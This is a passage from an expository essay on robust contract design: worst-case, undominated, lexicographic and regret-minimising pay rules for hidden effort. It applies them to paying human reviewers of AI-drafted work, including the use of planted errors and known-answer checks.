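x − c(x) + a·c′(x)

for every distribution of shocks with mean zero. The last term is negative and represents the surplus that the agent keeps.

Suppose c(x) = x²/2 and a = −0.2. The profit is then 0.8x − x²/2, which is highest at an effort of 0.8. The contract is

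w(y) = max(0.8y − 0.16, 0).

Even after the worst shock, an agent who works as intended produces 0.6 and is paid 0.32, which equals the cost of her effort. On average she produces 0.8 and is paid 0.48, so the principal's guarantee is 0.32. The best straight-line contract has a slope of 0.4 and guarantees only 0.16. If the principal could observe effort, the profit would be 0.5.

To prove that no contract guarantees more than 0.32, Carroll and Meng look for the noise that makes the principal's problem hardest. An agent with a good shock can always match the output of one with a slightly worse shock while doing less work. The contract has to leave her at least what she would gain by this, or she will do it. Asking for more effort after a given shock therefore raises pay after every better shock. If F is the probability that the shock is no higher than ε, and f is its density there, the full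 cost of inducing effort x at that shock is

c(x) + c′(x)(1 − F)/f.

The fraction is the probability of a better shock divided by the density at this one. Carroll and Meng choose an exponential distribution that starts at a and has mean zero, because the fraction is then −a at every shock, or 0.2 in the example. The best effort after any shock maximises x − x²/2 − 0.2x, which again gives 0.8 and a profit of 0.32. No contract earns more than 0.32 under exponential noise, and the contract above earns 0.32 under all noise. In Brooks and Du's terms, that contract's guarantee equals the potential of the exponential environment.

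This worst case is more plausible than all-or-nothing scores. It describes work in which most shocks are slightly bad and a few are very good. Carroll and Meng suggest that assuming a lower bound but no upper bound suits projects that might succeed wildly. This assumption fits test scores less well.

### Upper limits, missing limits and unknown averages

If a score can't exceed 100%, the noise has an upper limit, and constant effort is no longer best. An agent at the upper limit has the best possible shock, so asking more of her doesn't raise anyone else's pay. The principal should want the efficient level of effort from her, and less from agents with worse shocks. Carroll and Meng's optimal contract lets effort rise with the shock so that the principal's profit is linear in the shock. Average profit therefore still depends only on the mean shock.

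The improvement can be small. Suppose the shock in the example can't exceed 0.2. By Carroll and Meng's formulas, effort should rise from about 0.72 after the worst shock to 1 after the best, and the guarantee increases from 0.32 to 0.324. If the shock can't exceed 0.05, the guarantee is about 0.35. A principal who expects the upper limit to be high but doesn't know its value loses little by using the simpler contract, because the optimal effort approaches a constant as the limit rises. Carroll and Meng leave open whether choosing a contract at random could do better when there is an upper limit.

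A missing lower limit is far more damaging. With quadratic costs, the guarantee is (1 + a)²/2, where a is the worst possible shock, so it falls to 0.125 if shocks can be as bad as −0.5 and to zero if they can be as bad as −1. When the noise has no limit in either direction, no contract guarantees any profit from effort, whatever the cost function. The agent's surplus absorbs the profit, because the contract must make work worthwhile even after very bad shocks without ever paying less than zero, and agents with better shocks then collect large sums. Normal noise is unbounded, so a principal who starts from the normal model and drops the assumption about its shape, but keeps limited liability, has no guarantee. In practice scores usually have a floor, so the principal has reason to find out how far below a careful worker's average they can fall.

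Both theorems also assume that the employer knows the averages. A constant bias doesn't change effort, but it changes what the employer pays. In the example, if the employer values the effort itself and the lowest shock is still −0.2, an unknown bias of up to 0.1 in either direction means the profit could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.40.

Uncertainty about how the average score responds to effort also changes the effort. Suppose a linear contract pays nothing at a score of zero, x units of effort cost x²/2, and each unit is worth 1 to the employer. If the auditor registers all of the effort, the best slope is 0.5 and the profit is 0.25. If the employer knows only that the auditor registers between half and all of it, the linear contract with the highest guaranteed profit has a slope of two thirds and guarantees 0.22. Profit now varies with how much effort the auditor registers, so linear pay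 no longer has the property that both proofs depend on. A nonlinear contract might do better.

Carroll and Meng's result depends on additive noise, a known mean, risk-neutral parties, limited liability and a floor without a ceiling. They acknowledge that a reader could take this as evidence against the argument from reliability, because the argument seems to work only under a very particular combination of conditions.

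### When the agent's knowledge is uncertain too

The agent in these models understands the noise perfectly. Rosenthal (2025), in *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs*, drops this assumption. The principal has its own view of how scores vary, and both sides agree on the average at each level of effort. The principal doesn't know what else the agent believes, so it can't be sure how she will respond to a contract. It chooses the contract with the highest guarantee across all the beliefs she might hold.

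In one of Rosenthal's examples, output lies between 0 and 160. Low, medium and high effort cost the agent 0, 5 and 20 and produce 40, 80 and 120 on average. The principal believes that output always equals its average. A linear contract that ensures high effort must pay the agent at least three eighths of output, because high effort costs 15 more than medium effort and produces 40 more. That leaves the principal at most 75.

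A contract that pays the agent only the output above 80 does better. Low effort looks most attractive to her if she believes it produces 160 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, which gives her an expected payment of 20. High effort pays her at least 40 on average whatever she believes, leaving at least 20 after its cost, so she never strictly prefers low effort. She may prefer medium effort, but the principal expects 80 either way, from an output of 80 with no pay or an output of 120 with pay of 40.

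This contract has the same shape as Carroll and Meng's, flat at first and then rising in a straight line. Rosenthal proves that some contract of this shape is always optimal when both sides agree on the averages. The flat part is safe only if extreme scores are fairly limited. If output can reach 250, the agent may believe that low effort gives 250 with probability 0.16. She then expects pay of 27.2 from low effort, which is more than the 20 she is sure of from high effort. The guarantee of the kinked contract falls to 40, and paying three eighths of output is again the best choice.

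Rosenthal gives a sufficient condition for fully linear pay. The possible scores must extend beyond the range of averages, on both sides, by at least 1.62 times the width of that range. A reviewer whose average runs from 70 to 80 out of 100, depending on her care, meets this condition, but one whose average runs from 80 to 95 doesn't, because scores can't go far enough above 95. When the condition holds, the principal can't raise the guarantee by offering a menu of contracts or by choosing one at random.

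The proof relies on an agent whose beliefs lead her to respond to any contract as if it were linear. Rosenthal points to evidence that many people misread nonlinear payment schemes as linear. Another argument for linear pay is therefore that it is easy to understand.

Rosenthal also allows for disagreement about the averages. If the principal doesn't know how strongly the agent thinks effort affects them, linear pay can still be best, with a rate high enough for the agent who thinks effort matters least. This requires everyone to agree that more effort never lowers the average, and the principal to value output in proportion to its amount. The possible beliefs must also include one under which every increase in effort adds less to the average than under any other. Under these conditions, part of the mean-only theorem's result holds even when the average is in doubt, but the principal is uncertain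 only about the agent's beliefs and still relies on its own.

In *Moral Hazard, Uncertain Technologies, and Linear Contracts*, Dumav and Khan model a principal and an agent who both have imprecise information about how actions affect output. The agent's information is at least as precise as the principal's, and each side judges a contract by its own worst case. Linear contracts that align the two sides' pessimistic expectations are optimal, even if the principal doesn't know exactly how far its information differs from the agent's. A buyer and an AI provider may be in a similar position when the provider has tested its own product but can't predict how it will perform on the buyer's documents.

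Risk aversion complicates the case for linear pay, because an agent who dislikes risk cares about more than her average pay. Mastrolia and Possamaï (2015), in *Moral Hazard under Ambiguity*, return to Holmström and Milgrom's continuous-time model and suppose that neither side knows the volatility of output. Each side has a range of volatilities that it considers possible and plans for the worst one in it. If Y is total output at the end of the contract, the optimal contract in the simplest version has the form

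zY + ½γV + δ,

where z, γ and δ are constants. V is the quadratic variation of output, the sum of its squared changes over very short intervals, which measures how volatile output actually was. Pay is linear in two quantities, and the second term lets the contract shift volatility risk from one side to the other. An employer could use such a contract only if it recorded results continually, because the final total doesn't reveal V.

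The model breaks down if the two ranges don't overlap. Suppose the principal is sure the variance is between 1 and 2, and the agent is sure it is between 3 and 4. They can bet on the variance, and both expect to win. By raising the stakes, the principal can get as close as it likes to the highest utility its preferences allow, without solving the incentive problem. Mastrolia and Possamaï liken this to arbitrage and argue that models need to exclude it. The bet resembles the one in Carroll's auction and shows that a worst-case model can also produce odd contracts if it fixes beliefs too rigidly.

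The answer changes more sharply when the principal knows the distribution and only the agent is unsure of it. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2011), in *Knightian uncertainty and moral hazard*, study an agent who has a set of beliefs and will choose one action over another only if it is better under all of them. They give conditions under which the unique optimal contract divides the possible outputs into two groups, paying a flat amount for one group and the same amount plus a fixed bonus for the other. This result holds if the agent's utility is linear in money or has limited curvature.

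A rough intuition is that such an agent worries about careful work earning the lowest wage and careless work earning the highest, and she worries more as the gap between the two wages widens. Once the principal has compensated the agent for the gap, it should pay the high wage for every score that is good enough evidence of care and the low wage for the rest, because intermediate wages would weaken the incentive without reducing the gap. In other work, Dumav and Khan give conditions under which a flat payment plus a bonus is enough to induce an action under three different models of how an agent treats ambiguity, though this isn't necessarily the cheapest contract in each.

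Burkett and Rosenthal (2024), in *Statistical uncertainty and coarse contracts*, show how the best contract changes as a risk-averse agent of this type learns more. If she is very uncertain, the optimal contract generally has two levels of pay. The number of levels grows as she becomes more certain, and when little uncertainty remains, pay varies fully with the outcome, as in the classical model. They interpret her uncertainty statistically, as if she and the principal had both observed the same record of independent outcomes. On this reading, an annotation company might start with a pass/fail bonus and move to finer pay as scored batches accumulate, provided it shows the annotators those scores.

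## The case for criteria between worst case and average

An employer who ranks contracts by their guarantees doesn't need probabilities, but ignores how each contract performs outside its worst case. The ranking also depends on exactly which possibilities the employer included in the ambiguity set. Several economists have looked for criteria that use more information than the worst case.

### Problems with worst-case choice

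*Proper Robustness and the Efficiency of Monopoly Screening* (Kambhampati, 2024) uses small payoff tables to illustrate two problems. The table below combines these examples, with contracts as the options and three possible noise distributions.

| Contract | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Noise 3 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

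A worst-case designer is indifferent between A, C and D. Yet A dominates C, meaning that it earns at least as much under all three distributions and more under two of them, so there is no reason to pick C. A doesn't dominate D, which earns more under noise 3. But a designer cautious enough to reject B, which earns nothing under noise 1 and 6 otherwise, should presumably also care that A earns at least 3 outside the worst case, while D can earn as little as 2. The worst-case criterion gives no weight to this difference.

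Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, show that a guarantee can also fail when the ambiguity set, the set of distributions considered possible, is slightly wrong. Suppose a seller knows only that the median buyer values a good at $100. Posting a price of $100 sells it at least half the time and so guarantees $50 on average, which is the best possible guarantee. But if the seller is wrong about the median by $1, and half of buyers value the good at $99 and the rest at nothing, the seller earns nothing. Ball and Kattwinkel call a guarantee robust only if it still approximately holds at every distribution close enough to the ambiguity set, where moving probability between neighbouring values counts as a small change.

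Pay for hidden effort can have the same weakness. The reviewer averages 80 when she is careful, so the $30 bonus for a score of at least 76 is enough to keep her careful if the noise never exceeds 4 points. But if the noise is +4.1 or −4.1 with equal odds, a careful batch scores 84.1 or 75.9 and earns the bonus only half the time, so she skims. A cutoff of 75 costs the same and works for any noise below 5 points, but an employer who is certain of the 4-point limit has no reason to prefer it.

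Carroll and Meng's contract is fragile too, because an agent who gets the worst possible shock is only just willing to work. In the example with a worst shock of −0.2, the principal earns an average of 0.32 if shocks of +0.2 and −0.2 are equally likely. If the shocks are instead +0.21 and −0.21, the agent stops working after every bad shock, and the principal's average profit falls to 0.076.

Ball and Kattwinkel trace many of these failures to worst cases that put all their probability on a few exact values. The designer tailors the rule to those values, which makes it simple but brittle. They prove that, for a broad class of sales problems, such a worst case always makes a positive guarantee fragile. They also show that any mechanism that is best on average under some distribution is worst-case optimal for some ambiguity set. Worst-case optimality is therefore weak support for a rule unless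 the designer can justify the set.

### Replies from worst-case designers

Ball and Kattwinkel prove that, apart from some borderline cases, every guarantee is robust when the ambiguity set restricts only the mean of the unknown quantity or the averages of other continuous functions of it. They also find that in Carroll's model of unknown actions, any linear contract that pays the agent something keeps its guarantee. But a contract for an agent who searches among projects, which pays nothing until output passes a threshold, loses its whole guarantee if the one project the principal knows about costs the agent slightly more than expected.

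The theorem about means doesn't show that paying the reviewer $3 a point is safe, because it assumes the employer knows her two averages exactly. If she really averages 79.9 with care, she earns only $29.70 extra for work that costs her $30, so she skims. Adding a margin by paying $3.10 a point solves this cheaply. She then works carefully as long as care adds at least 9.7 points, and a careful batch costs the employer $8 more.

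The other two objections don't apply to this contract if care is valuable enough. Suppose the employer knows only the averages and the range of scores. Because the noise might be all-or-nothing, the cheapest reliable contract must pay nothing for a 0 and $300 for a 100. If it paid more than $3 a point for some score in between, a careless reviewer might get that score often and expect more than $210, while a careful one still expected $240. If it paid less than $3 a point for some score, a careful reviewer might get that score often and expect less than $240. In both cases, the reviewer would skim. The linear contract is therefore the only one with the highest guarantee, so no other contract dominates it or ties with it.

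Once the employer knows more, some designs tie on their worst-case guarantee, as the cutoffs of 75 and 76 do. Worst-case designers can then use a second criterion to choose among the tied designs without giving up any of the guarantee. Brooks and Du already treat the worst-case criterion as a way to find promising designs that still need checking.

Ball and Kattwinkel remedy fragile guarantees by enlarging the ambiguity set. The designer adds every distribution within a distance r of the original set and finds the rule with the best guarantee over the larger set. One suitable distance is the Wasserstein metric, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A rule's guarantee then changes continuously with r, so a distribution just outside the new set can reduce the payoff only slightly below the guarantee.

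Allowing for a slightly worse shock isn't enough. Carroll and Meng's contract for a worst shock of −0.22 guarantees 0.304, but it fails at −0.23, as the original does at −0.21. The remedy instead allows for distributions that sometimes produce shocks beyond the limit. The designer still has to choose r and how to measure distance, and Ball and Kattwinkel don't work out a new contract for hidden effort.

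### Removing dominated rules

The mildest alternative is to discard every rule that another rule dominates. Börgers, Li and Wang (2024), in *Undominated Mechanisms*, point out that a rule that dominates a worst-case choice must also have the highest guarantee, so the designer can switch to it without lowering the guarantee. The designer has to list the possible scenarios but doesn't need to assign them probabilities or assume a particular attitude to risk.

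Some published designs fail this test. In one auction problem, each of two bidders has a value spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller doesn't know how the values are related. Within a standard class of auctions, the highest guarantee comes from a second-price auction with a secret minimum price drawn evenly between 0 and 0.75. If both bidders offer 0.3, the minimum is low enough 40% of the time, so the seller earns 0.12 on average. Börgers and colleagues change only the rule for ties. In this example, they give each bidder a 40% chance of getting the object at 0.3, which doubles the seller's average revenue to 0.24. Bidders still have no reason to lie, because anyone who offered slightly more would have had a 40% chance of winning anyway. The change raises average revenue whenever ties have some probability and never lowers it. Börgers and colleagues also find that an auction designed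 to minimise regret is dominated in the same way.

A linear rule can also be a poor choice among rules with equal guarantees. Bayrak and Bichler (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Auction Design with Deferred Inspection*, study a seller who later learns what the object was worth to the buyer and can reward honest bids. A mechanism with linear payments has the highest guarantee, but so does one that allocates the object in the same way and takes as much as possible from each type of buyer. The second mechanism can earn more when the true distribution isn't the worst one.

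Dominance often leaves too many options. In the earlier table of large, medium and small bonuses, none dominates another. Börgers and colleagues show that if a seller facing one buyer knows only the range of possible values, every posted price in that range is undominated, and so is every lottery over such prices. Knowing more narrows the choice. If the seller knows that values between 0 and 1 follow either the distribution v or the distribution v², only single prices from 0.5 to about 0.58 are undominated by other single prices. Börgers and colleagues suggest applying dominance first and then another criterion. Their proofs cover sales and auctions, so they don't establish which evaluator contracts are undominated.

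### Looking past the worst case in order

Kambhampati breaks ties by continuing the cautious reasoning. The designer holds an ordered list of beliefs and compares two rules by their average payoffs under the first belief. If those are equal, the designer moves to the second belief, and so on. Three conditions restrict the list:

- The first belief puts all its weight on states where the chosen rule earns least.
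- States where the rule earns less enter the list before states where it earns more.
- Every possible state appears somewhere.

In the table of contracts A to D, a list of noise 1, noise 2 and noise 3, in that order, selects A. A ties with C and D under noise 1 and beats both under noise 2. The last condition rules out dominated choices, and the ordering applies the designer's caution to the rest of the table.

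A similar criterion, called leximin, sorts each rule's payoffs from lowest to highest and compares the sorted lists. It can select a different rule from Kambhampati's criterion. Suppose three rules earn (6, 3, 3), (3, 3, 6) and (4, 3, 4) in three states. Leximin selects the last rule, because its second-lowest payoff is 4 and the others' is 3. But for any relative odds of the first and third states, one of the other rules averages at least 4.5 across them, so Kambhampati's criterion rejects the last rule. If the designer can randomize between rules, both criteria select an even lottery over the first two.

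The designer needs a list of states but no numerical odds, and the payoffs largely determine the order of beliefs. The drawback is that the priorities are extreme. A would beat D even if D earned 1,000 under noise 3, and B would lose no matter how much it earned outside its worst case. Kambhampati's main theorem concerns a seller who offers goods of different quality to buyers with unknown tastes. Under the criterion, the seller gives every type of buyer the efficient quality, the one that creates the most total surplus. Kambhampati leaves other settings to future work, so there is no matching theorem for evaluator pay.

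### Using a best guess without lowering the guarantee

Many employers have a rough idea of the noise distribution but wouldn't rely on it alone. In *Robust Procurement Design*, Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2026) have a designer with such a guess first keep only the rules with the highest guarantee, then pick the one that does best on average under the guess. They compare this to the practice in oil and gas companies, where senior managers commonly approve a project only if it remains viable at low prices.

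In their model, a buyer purchases from a seller whose cost is private. Suppose q units are worth 10q − q²/2 to the buyer, and the seller's cost per unit is 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. The buyer's best guess is that all five costs are equally likely. The table gives the buyer's payoff under four purchasing rules.

| Rule | Cost 6 | Cost 5 | Cost 4 | Cost 3 | Cost 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess alone | 0 | 8 | 14 | 18 | 20 | 12 |
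| Four units for 24 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Efficient quantities | 8 | 8.5 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 | 9 |
| Best guess with highest guarantee | 8 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 10 |

A buyer who trusts the guess completely orders less from expensive sellers, and nothing from the most expensive one. This gives cheap sellers less reason to pretend to be expensive, but the buyer earns nothing if the cost turns out to be 6. Always buying four units for 24 guarantees 8, the most any rule can, but this rule is dominated. As Pavan notes in *Robust Contract Design*, procurement problems like this have infinitely many rules with the highest guarantee, and many of them are dominated.

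Mishra and colleagues keep the schedule based on the best guess but never let the quantity fall below the efficient amount for the most expensive seller, which is four units here. This costs the buyer 2 on average if the guess is right, but raises the guarantee from 0 to 8. Kambhampati's criterion selects the efficient quantities in the version of the problem that Pavan presents. Those quantities earn the buyer up to 1 more than Mishra and colleagues' rule when costs are fairly high, and up to 4 less when costs are low. A buyer with any faith in the guess would probably prefer Mishra and colleagues' rule because it uses the guess.

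The designer must specify both an ambiguity set and a best guess inside it. The procedure breaks ties, and Mishra and colleagues show that the chosen rule is undominated, but the procedure doesn't fix fragile guarantees. For example, if the seller's cost is 6.01 per unit, the seller refuses to supply four units for 24, and the buyer gets nothing.

The designer must also judge how much of a guarantee to demand. Mishra and colleagues extend the method to designers who require only a fraction of the highest guarantee, and this version seems more useful for evaluator pay. In the mean-only reviewer example, $3 a point is the only contract with the full guarantee, so the employer's best guess cannot affect the choice. An employer who accepts a smaller guarantee could use that guess to set a bonus that probably costs far less. However, the theorems cover sellers with private costs, and nobody has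 proved the corresponding result for reviewers with hidden effort and noisy scores.

### Minimising regret

Under minimax regret, the designer chose the medium bonus in the earlier bonus table, accepting a lower guaranteed profit to avoid missing a large profit when noise is low. As in worst-case design, the designer specifies an ambiguity set but no probabilities. With minimax regret, however, the choice also depends on which other contracts are available.

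Suppose the employer in that example could also offer a very large bonus that earns 120 under low noise and loses 20 under high noise. Its largest regret would be 60, so the employer wouldn't choose it. But adding it raises the best possible payoff under low noise from 100 to 120. The largest regret is then 50 for the medium bonus and 40 for the large one, so the employer switches from the medium bonus to the large one. Kambhampati considers this dependence on irrelevant alternatives a foundational problem with regret. A defender could reply that a missed opportunity is relevant whether or not the employer would have risked taking it.

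Regret guarantees can also be fragile. Ball and Kattwinkel examine a seller who believes that a buyer's value lies between $50 and $100. To minimize worst-case regret, the seller randomizes the price, charging exactly $50 about 31% of the time, which limits regret to about $35. But if the buyer's value is actually $49.99, the buyer never buys, and regret rises to about $50. To fix this, Ball and Kattwinkel spread that 31% probability over a range of prices below $50.

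Pavan also describes a ratio criterion, under which the buyer tries to secure the largest possible share of the efficient surplus. If the value of q units is proportional to the square root of q and the seller has a constant unit cost, the best rule pays the seller half of that value. The buyer then keeps half of the efficient surplus whatever the unit cost. This is another argument for proportional pay, though Pavan presents it for procurement, not hidden effort.

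Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2024), in *Regret-Minimizing Contracts*, study hidden effort. Their principal knows the probability of each outcome for every action but not what the actions cost the agent. Costs and the principal's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest difference between two possible values of the same cost. Regret is the principal's largest shortfall over all possible costs.

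A small uncertainty about costs can cause much larger regret. In a variant of their hardest case, each correct verdict is worth 1 to the employer. A careful reviewer is always correct, and a careless one is correct 80% of the time. Care costs the reviewer either nothing or 0.02. If it costs 0.02, she needs a bonus of 0.1 for each correct verdict to be careful. Without the bonus, the employer earns 0.8 instead of the possible 0.9. If care costs nothing, she is careful without the bonus, so paying it wastes 0.1. Every fixed contract therefore has a regret of at least 0.1, five times the uncertainty about the cost.

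Bernasconi and colleagues prove that some fixed contract always keeps regret to at most 4√(2δ). They also describe cases in which regret is at least √(2δ)/4 even if the principal draws contracts at random and lets the agent choose from a menu. Fixed contracts therefore achieve the best possible rate in the worst case, although lotteries and menus can still lower regret in particular problems. Collecting enough data to cut δ to a quarter of its value halves the bound. But the bound is loose, and to guarantee regret below 0.1 the principal must know the costs to within about 0.0003.

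Their proof starts from a contract p that is optimal for one possible set of costs and adds a linear part:

p + α(r − p),

where r is the principal's reward from each outcome. The agent now receives an extra share α of the principal's profit. Errors about costs can shift the agent's preference between two actions by at most 2δ. If the agent switches to an action that earns the principal less, the agent loses α times the difference, so the principal's loss from the switch can't exceed 2δ/α. The share itself costs at most α. Setting α = √(2δ) balances the two losses at 2√(2δ) in total. The optimal profit can differ by the same amount between two possible sets of costs, which gives the bound of 4√(2δ).

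A purely linear contract doesn't achieve this rate. In the earlier example with scores of 0, 1 and 2, the employer knew the cost of care exactly, so δ was zero, yet linear pay still had a regret of about 0.67, the extra amount it cost on average compared with a bonus for the top score. The combined contract keeps the bonus and adds only as much linear pay as the uncertainty about costs requires.

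Bernasconi and colleagues prove that, unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false, no fast algorithm can always find a contract whose regret is arbitrarily close to the smallest possible. They give fast approximations for problems where a short list of cost scenarios can represent the whole set. Their results could help an employer who has tested an audit thoroughly but doesn't know how tiring the work is. The results don't cover an employer who knows the reviewer's costs but not how the auditor's errors are distributed.

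## The case for changing the measurement: planted errors, known answers and second checks

All of these designs take the score as given and adjust the pay. An employer can also spend money on better measurement. She can plant mistakes in the work to see whether the reviewer catches them, mix in questions whose answers she already knows, or buy a second check when the first result leaves her in doubt. The argument for these methods is that they give her control over part of the process that generates the score, so she has less uncertainty to guard against. It is most persuasive when people review the work of an AI system that is usually right, because ordinary accuracy scores then provide very little information about the reviewers.

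### Why paying for accuracy gets expensive

In the model of *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, by Yin, Su and Li, an AI system drafts each item and gets it wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 at a cost c(e), and catches an error, if there is one, with probability q(e). The finished item is correct with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e)).

If the employer pays R for each correct item, the reviewer raises her effort e until R·p·q′(e) = c′(e). With q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, she chooses e = Rp, up to the maximum of 1. The share of errors she catches equals her effort.

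| AI error rate | Reward needed for effort 0.5 | Expected pay per item | Effort if the reward is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 0.005 |

An effort of 0.5 costs the reviewer only 0.125 per item in every row. Most of her pay is for drafts that were already correct. At a 1% error rate and a reward of 50, she could approve everything unread and still earn 49.50 per item. The employer can't take this money back because pay in the model can't fall below zero.

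Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) of the Wharton School call this the human–AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational firm may respond by delaying its use of advanced AI, dropping human review and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps reviewers alert.

The last response follows from the formula, perverse as it sounds. Suppose each missed error costs the firm 5,000. With a system that errs 10% of the time, a reward of 10 per item is enough to get full effort from the reviewer, who then catches every error. With a system that errs 1% of the time, full effort costs 100 per item, so the firm does better to drop the review and lose 50 per item on average, which is still more than the 10 it pays with the worse system.

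Bastani and Cachon advise firms to look for AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If all the errors of the system with a 1% error rate fall in an identifiable tenth of the items, the error rate among those items is 10%. The firm can then have only those items reviewed, at a reward of 10 each, which costs an average of 1 per item across the whole workload.

### When the error rate is unknown

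The employer needs to know the error rate p to set the reward. If she thinks it is 10% and offers 5, but it is actually 1%, the reviewer catches only one error in twenty and still collects about 4.95 per item. If she thinks it is 1% and offers 50, but it is actually 10%, she pays 50 per item when 4.75 would have been enough to get the effort she wanted. To guarantee an effort of at least 0.5, she must set the reward for the lowest error rate she considers possible. If she can't rule out rates arbitrarily close to zero, no finite reward is enough.

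An employer can't separate the AI's reliability from the reviewer's using accuracy data alone. The employer would see 99% accuracy if the AI errs 1% of the time and the reviewer does nothing, and also if the AI errs 10% of the time and the reviewer catches 90% of the errors.

The reviewer may not know the error rate either. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge what the AI can do and set their effort accordingly, so a better AI system doesn't always improve the joint result. In the formula above, such a reviewer sets her effort to R times what she believes the error rate is. With a reward of 5, she would keep her effort at 0.5 after the AI's error rate fell from 10% to 1%, until she noticed the improvement.

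Yin and colleagues prove that under linear accuracy pay, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. For a risk-neutral reviewer, the payment must still grow at least as fast as log(1/p) under any rule that raises pay with the number of correct items, including batch bonuses, random spot checks and payment for agreeing with other reviewers. This second bound is much weaker, because log(1/p) only doubles when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, while 1/p rises tenfold.

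The proof of the general result requires a single pay rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the rate and can verify large batches can pay far less. Suppose the AI errs 1% of the time, and the employer pays a bonus of 285 for each batch of 1,000 items in which at most five errors remain. The reviewer's best effort is then 0.5, which earns the bonus about 62% of the time, and the expected pay is 0.18 per item instead of 49.75. But if the AI errs 0.1% of the time, the reviewer almost always gets the bonus without doing anything. If it errs 10% of the time, earning the bonus would take an effort of about 0.95, which costs the reviewer about 450 per batch, more than the bonus, so the reviewer gives up. Much of the problem with accuracy pay therefore comes from not knowing the error rate. The employer also has to find out whether all 1,000 items are correct, and if she can do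 that cheaply, she hardly needs a reviewer.

### Planted errors

The remedy in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* is to reward the reviewer for errors whose frequency the employer sets. The employer makes the AI's answer wrong in a random share ρ of the items and pays a bonus b each time the reviewer corrects one of these plants. The reviewer knows ρ and b but can't tell which items are plants. If she is risk-neutral, she works until

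ρ·b·q′(e) = c′(e).

In the running example this gives e = ρb. With plants in 5% of the items and a bonus of 10, the reviewer's effort is 0.5. She corrects half of the plants, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.25 per item. The AI's own error rate, p, doesn't appear in the calculation, so neither side needs to know it. A risk-averse reviewer needs a larger bonus, but her effort still doesn't depend on p.

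The employer still needs some idea of how effort affects the catch rate and how burdensome it is to the reviewer, but mistakes about these are easier to notice. If effort is twice as burdensome as the employer assumed, the reviewer catches a quarter of the planted errors instead of half, and the employer can see the lower catch rate and raise the bonus.

Planted errors can also make worst-case pay cheaper. The employer had to offer $240 a batch to the reviewer who averaged 80 points with care and 70 without. Care cost her only $30, but she could already earn 70 points by skimming. Suppose the employer scores her on planted errors, and she catches 90% of them with care and 10% without. Paying $37.50 for catching all the planted errors in a batch, and proportionally less for catching fewer, makes care worthwhile at an expected cost of $33.75. This pay is linear, so it works for any distribution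 of catches with those two averages.

Even with planted errors, each real error costs more to find as the AI improves. At an effort of 0.5, the employer in the running example pays about 53 in bonuses for each real error the reviewer catches if the AI errs 1% of the time, and about 526 if it errs 0.1% of the time. Under accuracy pay, the employer would pay 9,950 per error caught at the 1% error rate. When the AI is good enough, human review may no longer be worth its cost, even if the employer has solved the incentive problem.

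Planted errors also cost money. Someone has to prepare them, and the reviewer spends time on items that yield no new information. Yin and colleagues work out the best balance for a company that uses human labels to estimate an average, such as the share of voters who approve of a politician's message. The company starts from the AI's predictions and adds annotators' corrections from a sample. If annotators catch half of the AI's errors, each correction counts double, because for every error caught there is probably another that was missed. The company should sample items more often where it expects the AI's predictions to be further off.

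In the quadratic example, the best bonus makes expected bonus spending per item equal to the fixed pay per item. Leaving aside the cost of preparing plants, each labelled item costs w₀ + e², where w₀ is the fixed pay, e is effort and e² is the expected bonus. The information the company gets per unit of money is proportional to e/(w₀ + e²), which is highest when e² = w₀. With fixed pay of 0.25 and plants in 5% of items, the best bonus is 10.

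In simulations with data from a Pew Research Center survey after the 2020 US election, the planted-error design needed about 80% less money than the alternatives to estimate approval with the same precision. In a study of protein structure, it needed about 70% less. The annotators were simulated and chose their effort by the model's formula, so the savings apply to people only if they respond as the model assumes. The alternatives also had to pay for an effort of 0.8, while the level in the planted-error design was not fixed, which may explain part of the difference. In another simulation, the design still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives when annotators put in only 25% to 75% of the effort the company expected.

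### Whether reviewers can spot the plants

A reviewer who can recognise planted errors has no reason to check anything else. If she recognises them perfectly, she corrects every one and ignores the ordinary drafts, and her employer still sees an excellent catch rate.

Partial recognition does less damage. Yin and colleagues replace ρ in the formula with the probability the reviewer assigns to an ordinary item being a plant. If this probability is 4% instead of 5%, effort in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.4. They simulate the same 20% reduction with the election data and find that the estimates are less precise but still better than the alternatives.

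They suggest two ways to make planted errors hard to recognise. The employer can alter a correct AI draft, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes that the AI would never make. Or she can reuse real AI mistakes that people have corrected. These look natural, but she needs a stock of them, and the stock contains only mistakes that somebody noticed. A reviewer's catch rate on these plants may therefore overstate how well the reviewer catches subtler errors, and adding more plants from the same stock won't reveal the overstatement.

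Planted errors work better when finding an error is harder than fixing it. A proofreader, for example, has to read a text closely to find a false statement but can correct it quickly. With plants in 5% of the items and an AI error rate of 1%, about five in six of the errors in the batch are plants, but knowing this doesn't save the reviewer any work, because she has to find an error before she can guess where it came from. Errors are harder to plant in numerical estimates, because a careful reviewer may reasonably accept a small change, while even a careless one will notice a large change.

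### Preference labels: experts or repeated items

Planting errors works only when there is a right answer. When annotators choose the better of two AI responses, there is often no right answer, because sensible people disagree. Companies commonly have an expert relabel a sample and count how often the annotator agrees with the expert. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares this with its own check, which is how often the annotator gives the same answer when an item is repeated.

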